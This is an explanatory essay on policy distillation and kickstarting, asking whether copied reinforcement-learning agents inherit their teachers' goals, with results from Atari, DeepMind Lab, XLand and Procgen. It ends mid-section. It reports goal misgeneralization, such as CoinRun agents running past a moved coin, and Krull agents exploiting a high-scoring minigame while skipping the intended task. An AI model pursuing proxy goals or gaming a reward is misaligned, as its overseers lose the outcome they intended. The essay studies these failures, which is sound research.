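# Policy distillation from reinforcement-learning experts and whether the copies inherit their teachers' goals

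## What imitation training fixes, and what would count as inheriting a goal

Policy distillation trains one neural network, the student, to act like another, the teacher. The teacher usually learned its behavior by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and shifts toward those that earn more reward. The student receives no rewards and learns only from the teacher's choices. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) mentions several reasons to use the method, including faster learning, single networks that handle many tasks, and network designs that nobody could train directly. A well-known example is Gato, a DeepMind network trained on the recorded behavior of hundreds of expert agents.

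Reinforcement learning often produces networks that behave as if they had a goal, such as reaching the exit of a maze or winning a game. A student trained to imitate such a network might acquire the same goal, in which case it would also head for the exit in mazes outside its training data. Or it might learn which way the teacher turns at familiar junctions but little that applies to new ones. Both students would behave the same way in familiar mazes, and the training method does little to determine which one it produces.

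### The vocabulary and the loss

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the basic setup as a loop in which an agent receives an observation from its environment and picks an action, and the environment responds with a new observation. A reward function scores each action in each state (the situation the agent is in). A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. After training, engineers normally freeze the network's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, and the policy runs without receiving reward.

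The simplest way to copy a policy is behavior cloning, which records pairs of situation and action from the teacher and trains the student to predict the action from the situation, much as an image classifier learns to predict labels. Policy distillation also includes training the student to match the teacher's full set of action probabilities. In on-policy distillation, the student acts and the teacher scores the states the student reaches. In kickstarting, the student learns from reward, with an added pull toward the teacher that usually weakens over time.

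In the plain version, where the teacher generates the data, Czarnecki and colleagues write the loss as a cross-entropy summed over the teacher's trajectories. Averaged per state, it is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\pi}\Big[-\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the teacher, $\pi_\theta$ is the student, and $d_\pi$ is the distribution of states that the teacher visits. The bracketed term is smallest when the student gives every action the same probability as the teacher. Even then it stays above zero if the teacher sometimes varies its actions, because those actions can't be predicted perfectly. The excess over this minimum is the KL divergence, which measures how far the student's action probabilities are from the teacher's.

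The subscript in the formula means that each state is weighted by how often the teacher visits it, so states the teacher never visits have weight zero. Two students can have the same loss, even the lowest possible loss, and do opposite things in those states. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that this is a practical problem with skilled teachers in particular. A nearly deterministic teacher passes through a small fraction of the possible states. It may have learned to handle many others during its own training, but the student gets no chance to copy that behavior.

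Cloning can still work very well. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, which is the cross-entropy above applied to recorded actions. Suppose the teacher always does the same thing in the same state, and the student applies one rule throughout an episode and has a network that can represent the teacher. The student's shortfall in reward then shrinks in proportion to the number of recorded episodes and, provided the total reward stays within a fixed range, does not grow with the length of an episode. Their experiments with reinforcement-learned experts on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider supported this. But the theorem guarantees that the student matches the teacher's reward only in the environment that the recordings came from, and does not cover a changed environment.

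### A corridor with the goal at one end

In a hypothetical corridor, an agent can step left or right. It sees the whole corridor, including a marked goal, and in every recording the goal is at the right end. The teacher steps right with probability 0.99 and left with probability 0.01.

At least two rules, "go to the goal" and "go right", reproduce this perfectly. Both give the right-hand action a probability of 0.99 in every recorded state, so both have the minimum possible loss, 0.056 nats per state (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). Their losses would still be equal after a million more recordings of the same kind.

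Now suppose the teacher does go to the goal, and the goal is at the left end in a few recordings. In those recordings, the teacher steps left with probability 0.99, while a student that follows "go right" gives that action a probability of only 0.01.

| Position of the goal | Teacher's usual step | Loss of "go to the goal" | Loss of "go right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right end | Right, 0.99 | 0.056 nats | 0.056 nats |
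| Left end | Left, 0.99 | 0.056 nats | 4.56 nats |

The difference in the bottom row is 0.98 × ln 99, or about 4.5 nats, which is eighty times the floor. But if one state in 1,000 is of this kind, the wrong rule raises the average loss by only 0.0045 nats.

The left-goal recordings add only that small amount to the average loss, but they are strong evidence about which rule is correct. A single typical one favors "go to the goal" over "go right" by 99 to 1, and a dataset of a million states would hold a thousand of them. A learner that compared only these two rules would settle on "go to the goal" almost at once. Yet training that stops within 0.005 nats of the best achievable loss can leave "go right" fully in place. A real network can also learn to go right in general and memorize the exceptions, which brings the loss to its minimum without determining what the network will do in a left-goal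 corridor it has not seen.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) give the closest formal counterpart, for agents trained on reward, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level distinguishing if an agent loses some of the true reward by pursuing a stand-in goal there. Suppose training gets within some tolerance of the best average return, with returns scaled from 0 to 1. Their first theorem shows that if the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than that tolerance, some policy passes training and then pursues the stand-in goal perfectly after deployment. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, so they also ran experiments. In one maze, a mouse had to reach cheese that was usually in the top left corner. Standard training produced mice that went to the corner until about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold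 was also about 10% in a task with keys and chests, and about 1% in a maze with cheese on a dish.

One state in 1,000 is well below all of those figures, but the comparison is rough. Cloning may be more sensitive to rare disagreements than reward training, because the cloning loss grows without limit as a wrong rule's probability for the correct action approaches zero, while a scaled return can fall by at most 1. By the arithmetic above, a student within a tolerance of ε nats can follow "go right" everywhere if 4.5 times the share of left-goal states is below ε.

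### Which diversity helps, and what the student adds

Diverse data, the usual remedy for this problem, helps only if it includes situations where the candidate goals call for different actions. Recordings from corridors of a thousand lengths and colors would make the student a better walker, but both rules would still fit the data equally well. The same is true of recordings that include the teacher's mistakes, which take the teacher to a few extra positions without moving the goal. On-policy distillation has the same limit, because a student that wanders off gets the teacher's advice in more places, but only in corridors that the environment supplies. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem in reward-trained agents. Their game levels came from a generator built to produce variety, but agents in several of the games,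 including the platform game CoinRun, still learned the wrong goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues made rare levels more effective in training by having an adversary choose the levels on which the agent fell furthest short of the best possible return. In the cheese-in-the-corner maze, when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the total, every version of this method produced correct behavior, while standard training failed. A cloning counterpart would train the student on the states where it disagrees most with the teacher. This requires a teacher that can still be queried, so a fixed set of recordings is not enough.

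When the training data don't determine which goal an agent should pursue, the outcome depends on the learner. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) gives the clearest picture so far of how this happens. Brown and Young trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a given color and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained in one stage, but most trained in two stages with different objects. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which one it reached first. Training had not specified which object to choose, yet a single score per object, fitted on some of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the rest. Shape tended to matter more than color, and a preference from the first stage often survived the second.

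Langosco and colleagues had run a similar experiment with one agent, which they trained to reach a yellow line and then offered a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so there color won. Both groups trained networks on images of mazes with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the tie broke in opposite directions. It would be rash, then, to assume that a student breaks ties the way its teacher did, particularly if the student has a different architecture or arrives with earlier training of its own. (All of these agents learned from reward. That clones have biases of the same sort is an inference, though a fairly safe one.)

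### Three things a student might inherit

"The student inherited the teacher's goal" can mean several things, and some of the disagreement about distillation comes from running them together.

The first candidate is the reward that the teacher trained on. Langosco and colleagues call this the intended objective and contrast it with the behavioral objective, which is what the trained agent appears to optimize. An agent shows goal misgeneralization when, off-distribution (in situations unlike its training data), it stays competent but pursues an outcome other than the one the reward was meant to specify. A corridor teacher rewarded for reaching the goal might well have learned to go right, and a perfect copy would also go right. The copy would then have the teacher's learned goal but not the intended objective, because of how the teacher was trained rather than because distillation failed.

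An agent may not have a single learned goal. Many reinforcement-learning agents have an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and critic of one agent had learned different proxies for the reward. Policy distillation copies the actor's behavior, so it doesn't transfer what the critic learned unless that shows up in the actions.

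The third candidate is the teacher's action frequencies, which are all the loss measures. A student can match them in every recorded state, including the 1% of steps in the wrong direction, and still have no stable tendency in other states.

The corridor example also shows a limit on what a student can inherit from its teacher. Suppose one teacher goes to the goal and another goes right, and their action probabilities are identical in ordinary corridors. Their recordings then carry the same information, so two students, one trained on each teacher's recordings with the same starting weights and data order, would be identical. Each may still pursue something when the goal moves, but its choice between the two goals cannot have come from its teacher, because swapping the teachers changes nothing. Real teachers are seldom so perfectly matched. A goal-seeking teacher might hesitate slightly more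 when the goal is far away, and a student trained on full action probabilities could learn that difference. Only experiments can settle whether such traces are enough to carry a goal.

### Goal pursuit as behavior

Looking inside a network for a goal is difficult, so a definition in terms of behavior is more useful here. The forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* quotes one from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who calls an agent goal-directed if its behavior in new circumstances can be predicted by working out what would best achieve a particular goal. Shah's example of why the circumstances must be new is a pair of tic-tac-toe players, one that searches through future moves and one that looks up its moves in a giant table. They play ordinary tic-tac-toe identically, but only the searcher can adjust if the rules change.

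Goal pursuit here means behavior that keeps leading to the same outcome when the goal's location, the available routes or the available information change. Five tests follow from this definition. Their names are not standard terms.

- The moved-goal test puts the goal where it never was in training and checks whether the agent goes there. In the corridor, that is the left end.
- The blocked-route test closes the usual way. Wall off the corridor, open a side passage, and see whether the agent takes it.
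- The information test withholds a fact that the agent needs. Say the goal is behind one of two doors, and a sign around the corner shows which. An agent in pursuit of the goal goes to look at the sign, or plays safe if looking costs too much. The copy of a teacher that always knew the right door may just walk through one of them.
- The completion test is about finishing. In some positions many next actions look equally good because all of them keep the goal within reach, and an agent can drift among such positions indefinitely without a single identifiable mistake.
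- The conflict test makes an objective compete with another value, for instance by putting a hazard in front of the goal, and records which of them the agent gives up.

Passing one of these tests shows less than it seems to. A simple agent that keeps its right hand on the wall will get out of any maze whose walls all connect, including mazes it has never encountered, even though it has no representation of the exit. By the behavioral definition, it pursues the exit within that family of mazes, but it stops doing so in a maze with a free-standing block of walls, where it can circle forever. A claim that an agent pursues a goal therefore always needs to specify the range of environments it covers. Failures also need to be distinguished, because an agent that dithers when the goal moves has lost its competence, while one that goes straight to the old location is still competent but has shown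 a different goal.

Testing whether a student inherited its teacher's goal requires giving the teacher the same test. If the teacher walks past a moved goal, a student that does the same has copied it faithfully. If students of this type head for bright objects whatever they trained on, a student that finds a bright goal after it moves has not thereby shown that it inherited the teacher's goal. The most telling comparison would train otherwise identical students on two teachers with different goals.

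### Can a frozen copy be an agent?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent more strictly, as a system that would switch to another policy if its actions came to have different effects. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares, and there is cheese on the right nine times out of ten. If the cheese were moved so that it was usually on the left, and the mouse learned this, it would change its rule for choosing. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would have had the same shape even if the pipe had been wider.

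A thermostat doesn't meet this definition, because it would not adjust if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently for such a heater, so the thermostat and the process that created it meet the definition together. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process counts as an agent, but the finished policy generally does not, because its weights no longer change.

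By that standard, neither a clone with fixed weights nor its frozen teacher is an agent, so the standard doesn't distinguish between them. The processes that create them do differ. If the controls in the corridor were reversed, so that pressing right moved the agent left, a teacher retrained on reward would learn to press left. A student retrained on the old recordings would still press right, because its loss doesn't include the consequences of its actions. Cloning adapts only if someone retrains the teacher with the new controls and records it again. In *Discovering agents*, a forum discussion of the paper, a co-author suggested the term "proper agents" for systems that adapt by themselves, as opposed to those that inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. On this account, a clone inherits its agency from a teacher that itself inherited it from training.

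Fixed weights do not imply fixed behavior, however. A student that sees the goal at the left end and goes there has changed its action without changing a weight. A student with memory could also press right, notice that it moved left, and switch. This could be called a new policy or one fixed policy responding to a longer history, and the formal definition can't be applied until someone decides what counts as the policy. A commenter in the same discussion doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Several of the same researchers later took a more graded view in *Agency from a causal perspective* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues), which describes adaptation as happening to different degrees and at different speeds. It also notes that people can teach a language model some things in its prompt, without retraining. A frozen clone can meet the spirit of the definition this way,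 if it notices within an episode that its actions have new effects and still reaches the same outcome.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a graded measure that applies directly to a fixed policy. It measures how much better one can predict the policy's actions by assuming that it optimizes a given goal, with some allowance for incompetence, than by guessing at random. A mouse that goes toward visible cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. For a single step in the corridor with the goal always on the right, the formula gives 0.64 nats for both "go to the goal" and "go right". When the goal is at either end equally often, "go to the goal" still scores 0.64, but "go right" scores zero.

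## Policy distillation and kickstarting in Atari and DeepMind Lab

In November 2015, two groups published experiments in which a neural network learned to play Atari games by copying other networks rather than by learning from its own score. The teachers in both were deep Q-networks (DQNs). A DQN takes the last few frames of a game and estimates how many points will follow each joystick action, with later points counting for less. These estimates are called Q-values, and the DQN plays the action with the highest one.

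### Three ways to copy a Q-network

In *Policy Distillation*, Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2015) trained one DQN per game and then froze it. Each frozen teacher played for 500 hours, less than half its playing time during training. It chose 5% of its actions at random, which took it into a wider range of positions. The frames and the teacher's Q-values went into a rolling ten-hour buffer, and the student trained on that buffer.

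A Q-network offers more than one thing to copy. The student could learn to predict only the teacher's best action, which is ordinary behavior cloning. It could learn to reproduce the Q-values themselves, with a penalty for the squared error. Or it could match a set of probabilities computed from the Q-values, using the KL divergence:

$$L_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_i \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_i^T}{\tau}\right) \ln \frac{\mathrm{softmax}(q_i^T/\tau)}{\mathrm{softmax}(q_i^S)}$$

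Here $q_i^T$ and $q_i^S$ are the outputs of the teacher and the student for frame $i$, and the softmax function turns a list of numbers into probabilities. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ makes those probabilities favor the largest number more strongly. People who distill image classifiers usually raise the temperature, because the teacher tends to give one class nearly all the probability. Q-values are often almost tied, so Rusu and colleagues sharpened them instead and got the best results with a temperature of 0.01.

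Suppose two actions have Q-values of 2.00 and 2.03. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 0.49 and 0.51, so the student learns almost nothing about which is better. At 0.01 they are 0.05 and 0.95. If the gap were only 0.001, the lower temperature would still give a nearly even split, so the student would not be trained to strongly favor one action when the teacher's values for the two are almost equal.

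In a first comparison on four games, the students had the same architecture as their teachers. Their scores, as percentages of the teacher's, were:

| Game | Best action only | Q-values | Sharpened probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 77.6% | 33.9% | 94.7% |
| Freeway | 101.4% | 99.4% | 103.5% |
| Pong | 94.9% | 94.4% | 100.9% |
| Q\*bert | 147.6% | 122.2% | 155.0% |

Training reduced the squared error of the Breakout student that copied Q-values, but the student got only a third of the teacher's score because an error of a few hundredths barely increases that loss and can still change which action has the highest value. The student played badly despite a small loss, even in states that the data covered. In the corridor example, the average loss was tiny despite the wrong rule because the states that would reveal it were rare.

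The sharpened probabilities also show how strongly the teacher's estimates favored one action over another, which a plain record of moves does not. They omit the teacher's estimate of how well the game is going, because adding the same amount to every Q-value leaves the softmax unchanged. A winning position and a hopeless one can therefore produce identical targets.

### Small students, many games, and students that beat their teachers

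Rusu and colleagues then tested smaller students on ten games. Students with a quarter of the teacher's 1.7 million parameters averaged 108% of the teacher's score, and students with 7% of the parameters averaged 102%. The smallest students, with 62,000 parameters, averaged 84% but reached only 21% in Space Invaders.

They also trained single networks on several teachers at once. On three games, a distilled network averaged 117% of its teachers' scores, while a network of the same design trained directly on points reached 84%. A larger network distilled from ten teachers averaged 89%, ranging from 32% in Space Invaders to 155% in Seaquest. In preliminary experiments, training on points did no better than chance in most of the ten games.

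A student can outscore its teacher even though it was never trained on the score. One possible explanation, close to the one Rusu and colleagues give, is that distillation acts as a regularizer (something that stops a network from fitting noise). A DQN's estimates contain errors that vary from one position to the next. A student that learns the regular part of the teacher's behavior but misses some of these errors will make fewer mistakes, so its higher score doesn't have to mean that it picked up the teacher's goal and became better at pursuing it.

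Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Actor-Mimic*, used a similar loss with a temperature of 1, but had the student play the games while the teachers labeled the positions it reached. One student, no bigger than a single teacher, learned eight games. Its average scores ranged from 28% of the teacher's in Seaquest to 288% in Atlantis. The Atlantis figure mostly reflects an unstable teacher, whose average in its last ten evaluations was about a tenth of its best. The student's best score in Atlantis was 108% of the teacher's best.

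Parisotto and colleagues suggested that a poor teacher may be hard to copy in Seaquest. But Rusu and colleagues also had a weak Seaquest teacher, and all of their students outscored it. The different temperatures might partly explain this, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to tell.

Size was probably not the obstacle in Space Invaders either. Moniz, Patra and Garg (2019), in *Compression and Localization in Reinforcement Learning for ATARI Games*, used the Actor-Mimic approach to train students with 43,000 parameters, under 3% of the teacher's. Their Space Invaders student scored 1,325 on average, against the teacher's 1,388. The same small architecture scored 952 when it trained on points. Moniz and colleagues also mapped which parts of the screen most strongly activated the students' networks. These were often sensible features such as the ball and the paddle, but the networks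 also responded strongly to the on-screen score, which changes after important events but has no effect on play. So a student can make the right moves while relying partly on a cue unrelated to reaching the goal.

Actor-Mimic also included a transfer experiment. Parisotto and colleagues distilled larger students from thirteen games, removed the final layer, and used the remaining weights to initialize a DQN, which then trained on points in a new game. In Breakout, the pretrained network averaged 102 points after two million frames, while a randomly initialized one averaged 5. Pretraining hurt performance in Robotank, a first-person tank game unlike any in the original set, where the pretrained network scored 23 after ten million frames and the randomly initialized one scored 34.

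A second version trained the student to predict its teachers' hidden activations as well as their actions. Parisotto and colleagues compare this to a teacher explaining why to act in a certain way. The comparison is generous, because the activations may mostly encode details such as the ball's position. The student then trained on new games. In the shooting game Star Gunner, it scored 36,070 after five million frames, compared with 4,000 with ordinary distillation and 1,508 with random weights. In Breakout, it ended up below both alternatives. Each new game supplied its own reward, so the experiment measured whether the student's features were useful but not whether it had inherited any goal.

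### What an Atari score can test

Atari games are so predictable that a network could in principle memorize a long sequence of moves. To test for generalization, Rusu and colleagues started the evaluation from 100 positions per game that professional human players had reached, and made 5% of the agent's actions random. A student that had only memorized a sequence would have done badly. But the goal was the same from every starting position. In Pong, the student still had to get the ball past the same opponent on the same side of the screen.

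For that reason the scores can't substitute for a moved-goal test, and they are even weaker evidence about blocked routes, because the games kept their usual layouts. The information test hardly applies to games that show nearly everything on the screen. The scores come closest to serving as a completion test. Rusu and colleagues note that action values are nearly equal in many Atari states, and a student that dithered in all of them would score poorly over half an hour of play. A good score is therefore some evidence that the students kept making progress, at least in games where progress earns points.

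The conflict test needs two objectives that favor different behavior. Parisotto and colleagues found a good example in Krull, a game in which the player is supposed to complete several minigames. Every DQN they trained on it, with or without distillation beforehand, learned the same routine. The agent died quickly in the first minigame, ran to another one set in a spiderweb, where almost random jumping earns a huge number of points, and jumped in a corner until the spider ended the game. All of these networks had trained on the points, so their behavior is not evidence about copying. A student distilled from one of them would presumably repeat the routine and score well. Testing whether the student was pursuing points would require removing the points from the spiderweb and checking whether it still went there.

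### Whose states the student trains on

When only the teacher plays, the student never practices recovering from its own mistakes. One slip leads to an unfamiliar position, where another is more likely. Parisotto and colleagues cite earlier theory in which the resulting loss of reward can grow with the square of an episode's length when the teacher plays, but only in proportion to the length when the student plays. Foster and colleagues later identified conditions under which cloning can avoid this worst case. Still, Parisotto and colleagues got better results in practice when the student played.

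Czarnecki and colleagues sorted the methods by which policy acts, what the student has to match at each step, and what reward, if any, the student receives. In the table, π is the teacher, π_θ is the student, and H(p‖q) is the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log q(a) over actions a drawn from p. The last column shows whether the updates follow the gradient of some overall loss, as they normally do in training.

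| Variant | Who acts | Loss at each step | Reward | Gradient of a loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher distillation | Teacher | H(π‖π_θ) | None | Yes |
| On-policy distillation | Student | H(π‖π_θ) | None | No |
| Entropy-regularized | Student | None | Teacher's log-probability of the student's action | Yes |
| N-distillation | Student | H(π‖π_θ) | Minus the next step's loss | Yes |
| Expected entropy-regularized | Student | H(π_θ‖π) | Teacher's log-probability of the next action | Yes |
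| Teacher-value reward | Student | None | Game reward plus the rise in the teacher's value estimate | Yes |

The "no" in the second row is their first theorem. When the student acts, a change in its weights has two effects. It changes how well the student agrees with the teacher in a given state, and it changes which states the student will visit. If ℓ(τ, θ) is the total disagreement over an episode τ, the full gradient has a term for each:

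$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\ell(\tau,\theta)] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\nabla_\theta\, \ell(\tau,\theta)] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\ell(\tau,\theta)\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(\tau)]$$

Ordinary on-policy distillation uses only the first term. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that, outside a special case, this term alone is not the gradient of any function, so the updates could in principle go in circles.

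In the simplest setting, where the student has a separate set of action probabilities for every state, it converges to the teacher in all the states that the teacher can reach. Adding a reward can prevent this convergence. Czarnecki and colleagues constructed a seven-state game in which the student must treat two states alike, although the teacher's advice applies to only one of them. The reward and the advice pull the student in different directions, and the balance between them depends on how often the student visits the state with the advice. As a result, the student's two parameters circle forever.

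Their second theorem shows that the missing term is restored if the student receives a reward at each step equal to minus its loss at the next step. This term is itself reinforcement learning, because it favors actions that lead to states where the student agrees with the teacher. It therefore gives the student an incentive, which the teacher lacks, to avoid states where it copies badly.

Czarnecki and colleagues compared the alternatives in 1,000 random mazes, each a 20-by-20 grid with scattered walls, rewards and penalties. They trained a teacher in each maze by reinforcement learning. A student that chose its own moves recovered the teacher's full performance in about a third of the steps that teacher-driven training needed. It also matched the teacher better in places the teacher rarely visited. The advantage shrank as the teacher's actions became more random, presumably because a more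 random teacher visits more of the maze. Training on states generated by purely random moves eventually gave the most complete copy, but it needed about ten times as many steps as student-driven training to recover the teacher's performance.

These students stored separate action preferences for each observation, as in a lookup table. This makes the comparison clean, but it also means that what a student learned in one square could not affect its behavior in a square that looked different. The experiment shows that student-driven training covers more of the relevant states. It can't show what a student will do in states that neither it nor the teacher has visited, and moving the goal creates many such states.

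### When imitation is reinforcement learning

The entropy-regularized method looks like another way to imitate the teacher, but it trains the student to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

This is an ordinary reinforcement-learning objective in which the reward at each step is the log of the probability that the teacher assigns to the student's action. It does not use the game's own reward.

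Suppose a teacher chooses between two doors, taking the left one 40% of the time and the right one 60%. The left door leads to a plain corridor, where for ten steps the teacher takes the obvious action with probability 0.99. The right door leads to an open room, where for ten steps it chooses evenly among four directions. A student that clones these choices perfectly will pick the right door 60% of the time. A student that maximizes the total log-probability the teacher assigns to its actions scores ln 0.4 + 10 ln 0.99, or about −1.0, by going left and ln 0.6 + 10 ln 0.25, or about −14.4, by going right. It will go left every time, because the teacher is more predictable there.

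Even in a single state the two objectives differ. The cloning loss is lowest when the student reproduces all of the teacher's probabilities. Czarnecki and colleagues show that the reversed cross-entropy, H(π_θ‖π), is lowest when the student always takes the teacher's most likely action. In the original corridor, where the teacher steps the wrong way 1% of the time, a clone would copy the wrong steps, while a student trained on the reversed cross-entropy would drop them. Rewarding the student's own entropy as well turns the reversed objective into a full KL divergence and removes this difference. The optimal student then copies the teacher exactly, so in the example it again chooses the right door 60% of the time. The objective would still give a student too limited to copy the teacher's behavior in the open room some incentive to avoid that room.

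"Pure imitation" therefore covers two kinds of training. In one, the student learns to give the right answer in each state, and its actions don't affect the loss. In the other, it learns from the consequences of its actions, but only as measured by the teacher's probabilities. The second kind could lead the student to do something like pursue a goal, but that goal would be to stay in states where the teacher is predictable, regardless of the teacher's own goal. The same distinction applies to on-policy distillation of language models.

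Czarnecki and colleagues also came close to running the most informative comparison, between identical students of teachers with different goals. In a corridor with a reward of +1 at the right end and −1 at the left, one teacher always went right and the other always went left, as if trying to get the lowest score. Students that cloned the first teacher quickly reached the best possible score, and students that cloned the second failed. The choice of teacher therefore determined which end the students went to. But the rewards never switched ends, so the experiment couldn't show whether the second group had learned to go left or to go to the end with the lower reward.

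### Kickstarting in DeepMind Lab

A student that only copies has little prospect of becoming much better than its teacher. Schmitt, Hudson and colleagues (2018), in *Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted one that would start from the teacher's skill and then move past it. They kept the usual reinforcement-learning loss and added a pull toward the teacher:

$$L_k = L_{\mathrm{RL}} + \lambda_k\, H(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S)$$

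The student $\pi_S$ chooses every action, and the teacher $\pi_T$ supplies its action probabilities for the states the student visits. The weight $\lambda_k$ can change at every training step $k$ and is meant to fall to zero. This method combines on-policy distillation with a reward, and in the seven-state game, training on that combination can cycle forever. Reducing the weight to zero removes this problem because the teacher no longer affects training.

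The tests used DMLab-30, a set of thirty tasks in the first-person 3D environment DeepMind Lab. They include finding a way through mazes, foraging and games of laser tag. A score of 100 means human-level performance on every task, and doing better than a human on one task can't make up for failing another. The teacher was a small network that had reached 39.7 after ten billion frames. The students had a larger network, and their results depended heavily on how long the teacher's influence lasted:

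| Weight on the teacher | Score after 1 billion frames | Score after 10 billion frames |
|---|---|---|
| None (trained from scratch) | 31.1 | 51.9 |
| Constant at 1 | 40.0 | 41.2 |
| Constant at 2 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 1 billion frames | 41.3 | 59.4 |
| From 1 to 0 over 2 billion frames | 40.1 | 60.8 |
| From 1 to 0 over 4 billion frames | 39.9 | 53.1 |
| Adjusted automatically | 39.4 | 56.9 |

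Every kickstarted student was well ahead after a billion frames. The students with a constant weight then stopped improving just above the teacher's level, even though they still received reward and their network was capable of much more. Population-based training, which adjusted the weight automatically, reduced the teacher's influence to almost nothing after about two billion frames. In this method, several agents train in parallel, and the weaker ones periodically copy the network weights and settings of the stronger ones.

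Schmitt and colleagues also gave a student a separate expert teacher for each task. That student scored 73.8, compared with 51.9 for training from scratch, and reached a score of 50 in about a tenth of the frames that training from scratch needed. A student of the same design that trained only on the distillation loss, without reward, did clearly worse than the kickstarted students, and the gap widened as training went on.

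One task shows how much a student can learn from a teacher's actions. The agent has to reach a goal in a random maze several times in a row, starting each attempt from a random place. The maze and the goal stay the same for the whole episode, but an agent that can't remember the maze between attempts will not score above 300. The multitask agent that trained from scratch never learned to remember, while the kickstarted student did. The loss compared only the agents' action probabilities, not their memories. But the teacher's next turn depended on where it had found the goal before, so the student could predict that turn only by storing the same information.

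Because the goal was in a different place in each episode, the training data also distinguishes "go to the goal" from "go right". The result is weak evidence that copying can produce the mechanisms that goal pursuit requires, because the student was also rewarded for reaching the goal. Once the teacher had shown it how to remember, it could have learned the rest from reward.

The laser-tag tasks raise the same difficulty. With three opponents in the maze, the expert learned to hunt them. With one opponent, encounters were so rare that neither the expert for that task nor the agent trained from scratch learned anything. The kickstarted student mastered both versions. The automatic adjustment soon cut the one-opponent expert's weight to zero, and what the student had learned from the other expert carried over. The student appears to have taken its teacher's aim into a new situation, but it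 was also collecting reward there. A student that already chases opponents will run into the lone one often enough to learn the rest from the reward.

### Generations of agents in XLand

DeepMind later used kickstarting to train successive generations of agents. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes five generations trained in XLand, a simulated 3D world with an enormous range of games. The best agent of each generation became a teacher for the next. When the researchers let the fourth generation continue training for as long as the fifth, the fifth still did better.

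AdA, an agent built to work out the rules of an unfamiliar XLand task within a few attempts, depended even more on this method. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) reports that a network with 265 million parameters in its main component did worse than one with 23 million when both trained from scratch. When the small network served as its teacher for the first four billion steps, the large one clearly did better than the small one. Distillation helped even when teacher and student were the same size and the teacher's training experience was counted in the student's total. The suggested explanation is that networks trained from scratch form poor internal representations early on and have trouble getting rid of them, which would mean that the teacher helps mainly by giving the student a better start.

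One scene from XLand looks a lot like a blocked-route test. The fifth-generation agent had to reach a purple pyramid on an upper floor in a world without a ramp. That could not happen in training, because the generator always made the floors accessible. The agent threw objects around until a slab came to rest against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up. The XLand researchers acknowledge that the throwing may have been only a habit of moving things around when nothing else works. Even if the agent meant to make a ramp, it had trained on reward and received a description of its current goal as input, so it didn't need to inherit that goal from a teacher.

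### Why copying can't take the credit

If a kickstarted student's teacher has learned only to go right in the corridor, the student will also go right while the teacher's weight is high. Once the weight falls, the student can learn to turn around in the occasional corridor with its goal on the left, because going right earns no reward there. With enough of those corridors, it will learn to go to the goal wherever it is, and will pass the moved-goal test that its teacher would have failed. In the DMLab-30 run with automatic adjustment, the student learned almost entirely from reward for eight billion of the ten billion frames, which is ample time for this kind of correction. Reward also determined how much the student copied, because population-based training kept the settings of the highest-scoring agents.

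In XLand, a teacher and its students trained on different rewards. To encourage exploration, the first two generations earned reward for reaching a goal, then for undoing it, then for reaching it again. The third generation started out with a second-generation teacher but trained on the ordinary reward, which an agent earns for as long as the goal condition holds. The teacher could get at least some reward in 91% of the test tasks, but its scores were often low, and its students soon surpassed it. Students that kept undoing their goals would have lost reward, so this suggests that they kept the teacher's skills but mostly stopped undoing goals they had reached.

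The teacher may still influence the student's choices when they don't affect the reward. Brown and Young found that preferences from a first stage of training often survived a second stage with a different target, and imitation could serve as such a first stage. If two objects always appeared together during reward training, a kickstarted student might later choose between them as its teacher would. To test this, researchers would need to kickstart identical students from teachers with different preferences, then offer them a choice on which the reward had never depended. A simpler approach is to train the copy without reward and test it in levels it has never seen.

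## Procgen games: copies tested on new levels and moved goals

Procgen is a set of sixteen simple video games in which a program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. They can also edit the levels to put the goal somewhere unusual. Researchers have tested agents trained on reward in these edited levels, but the studies of copies described below used only ordinary new levels.

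### What the teachers pursue

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Touching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. Langosco and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end. When they then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

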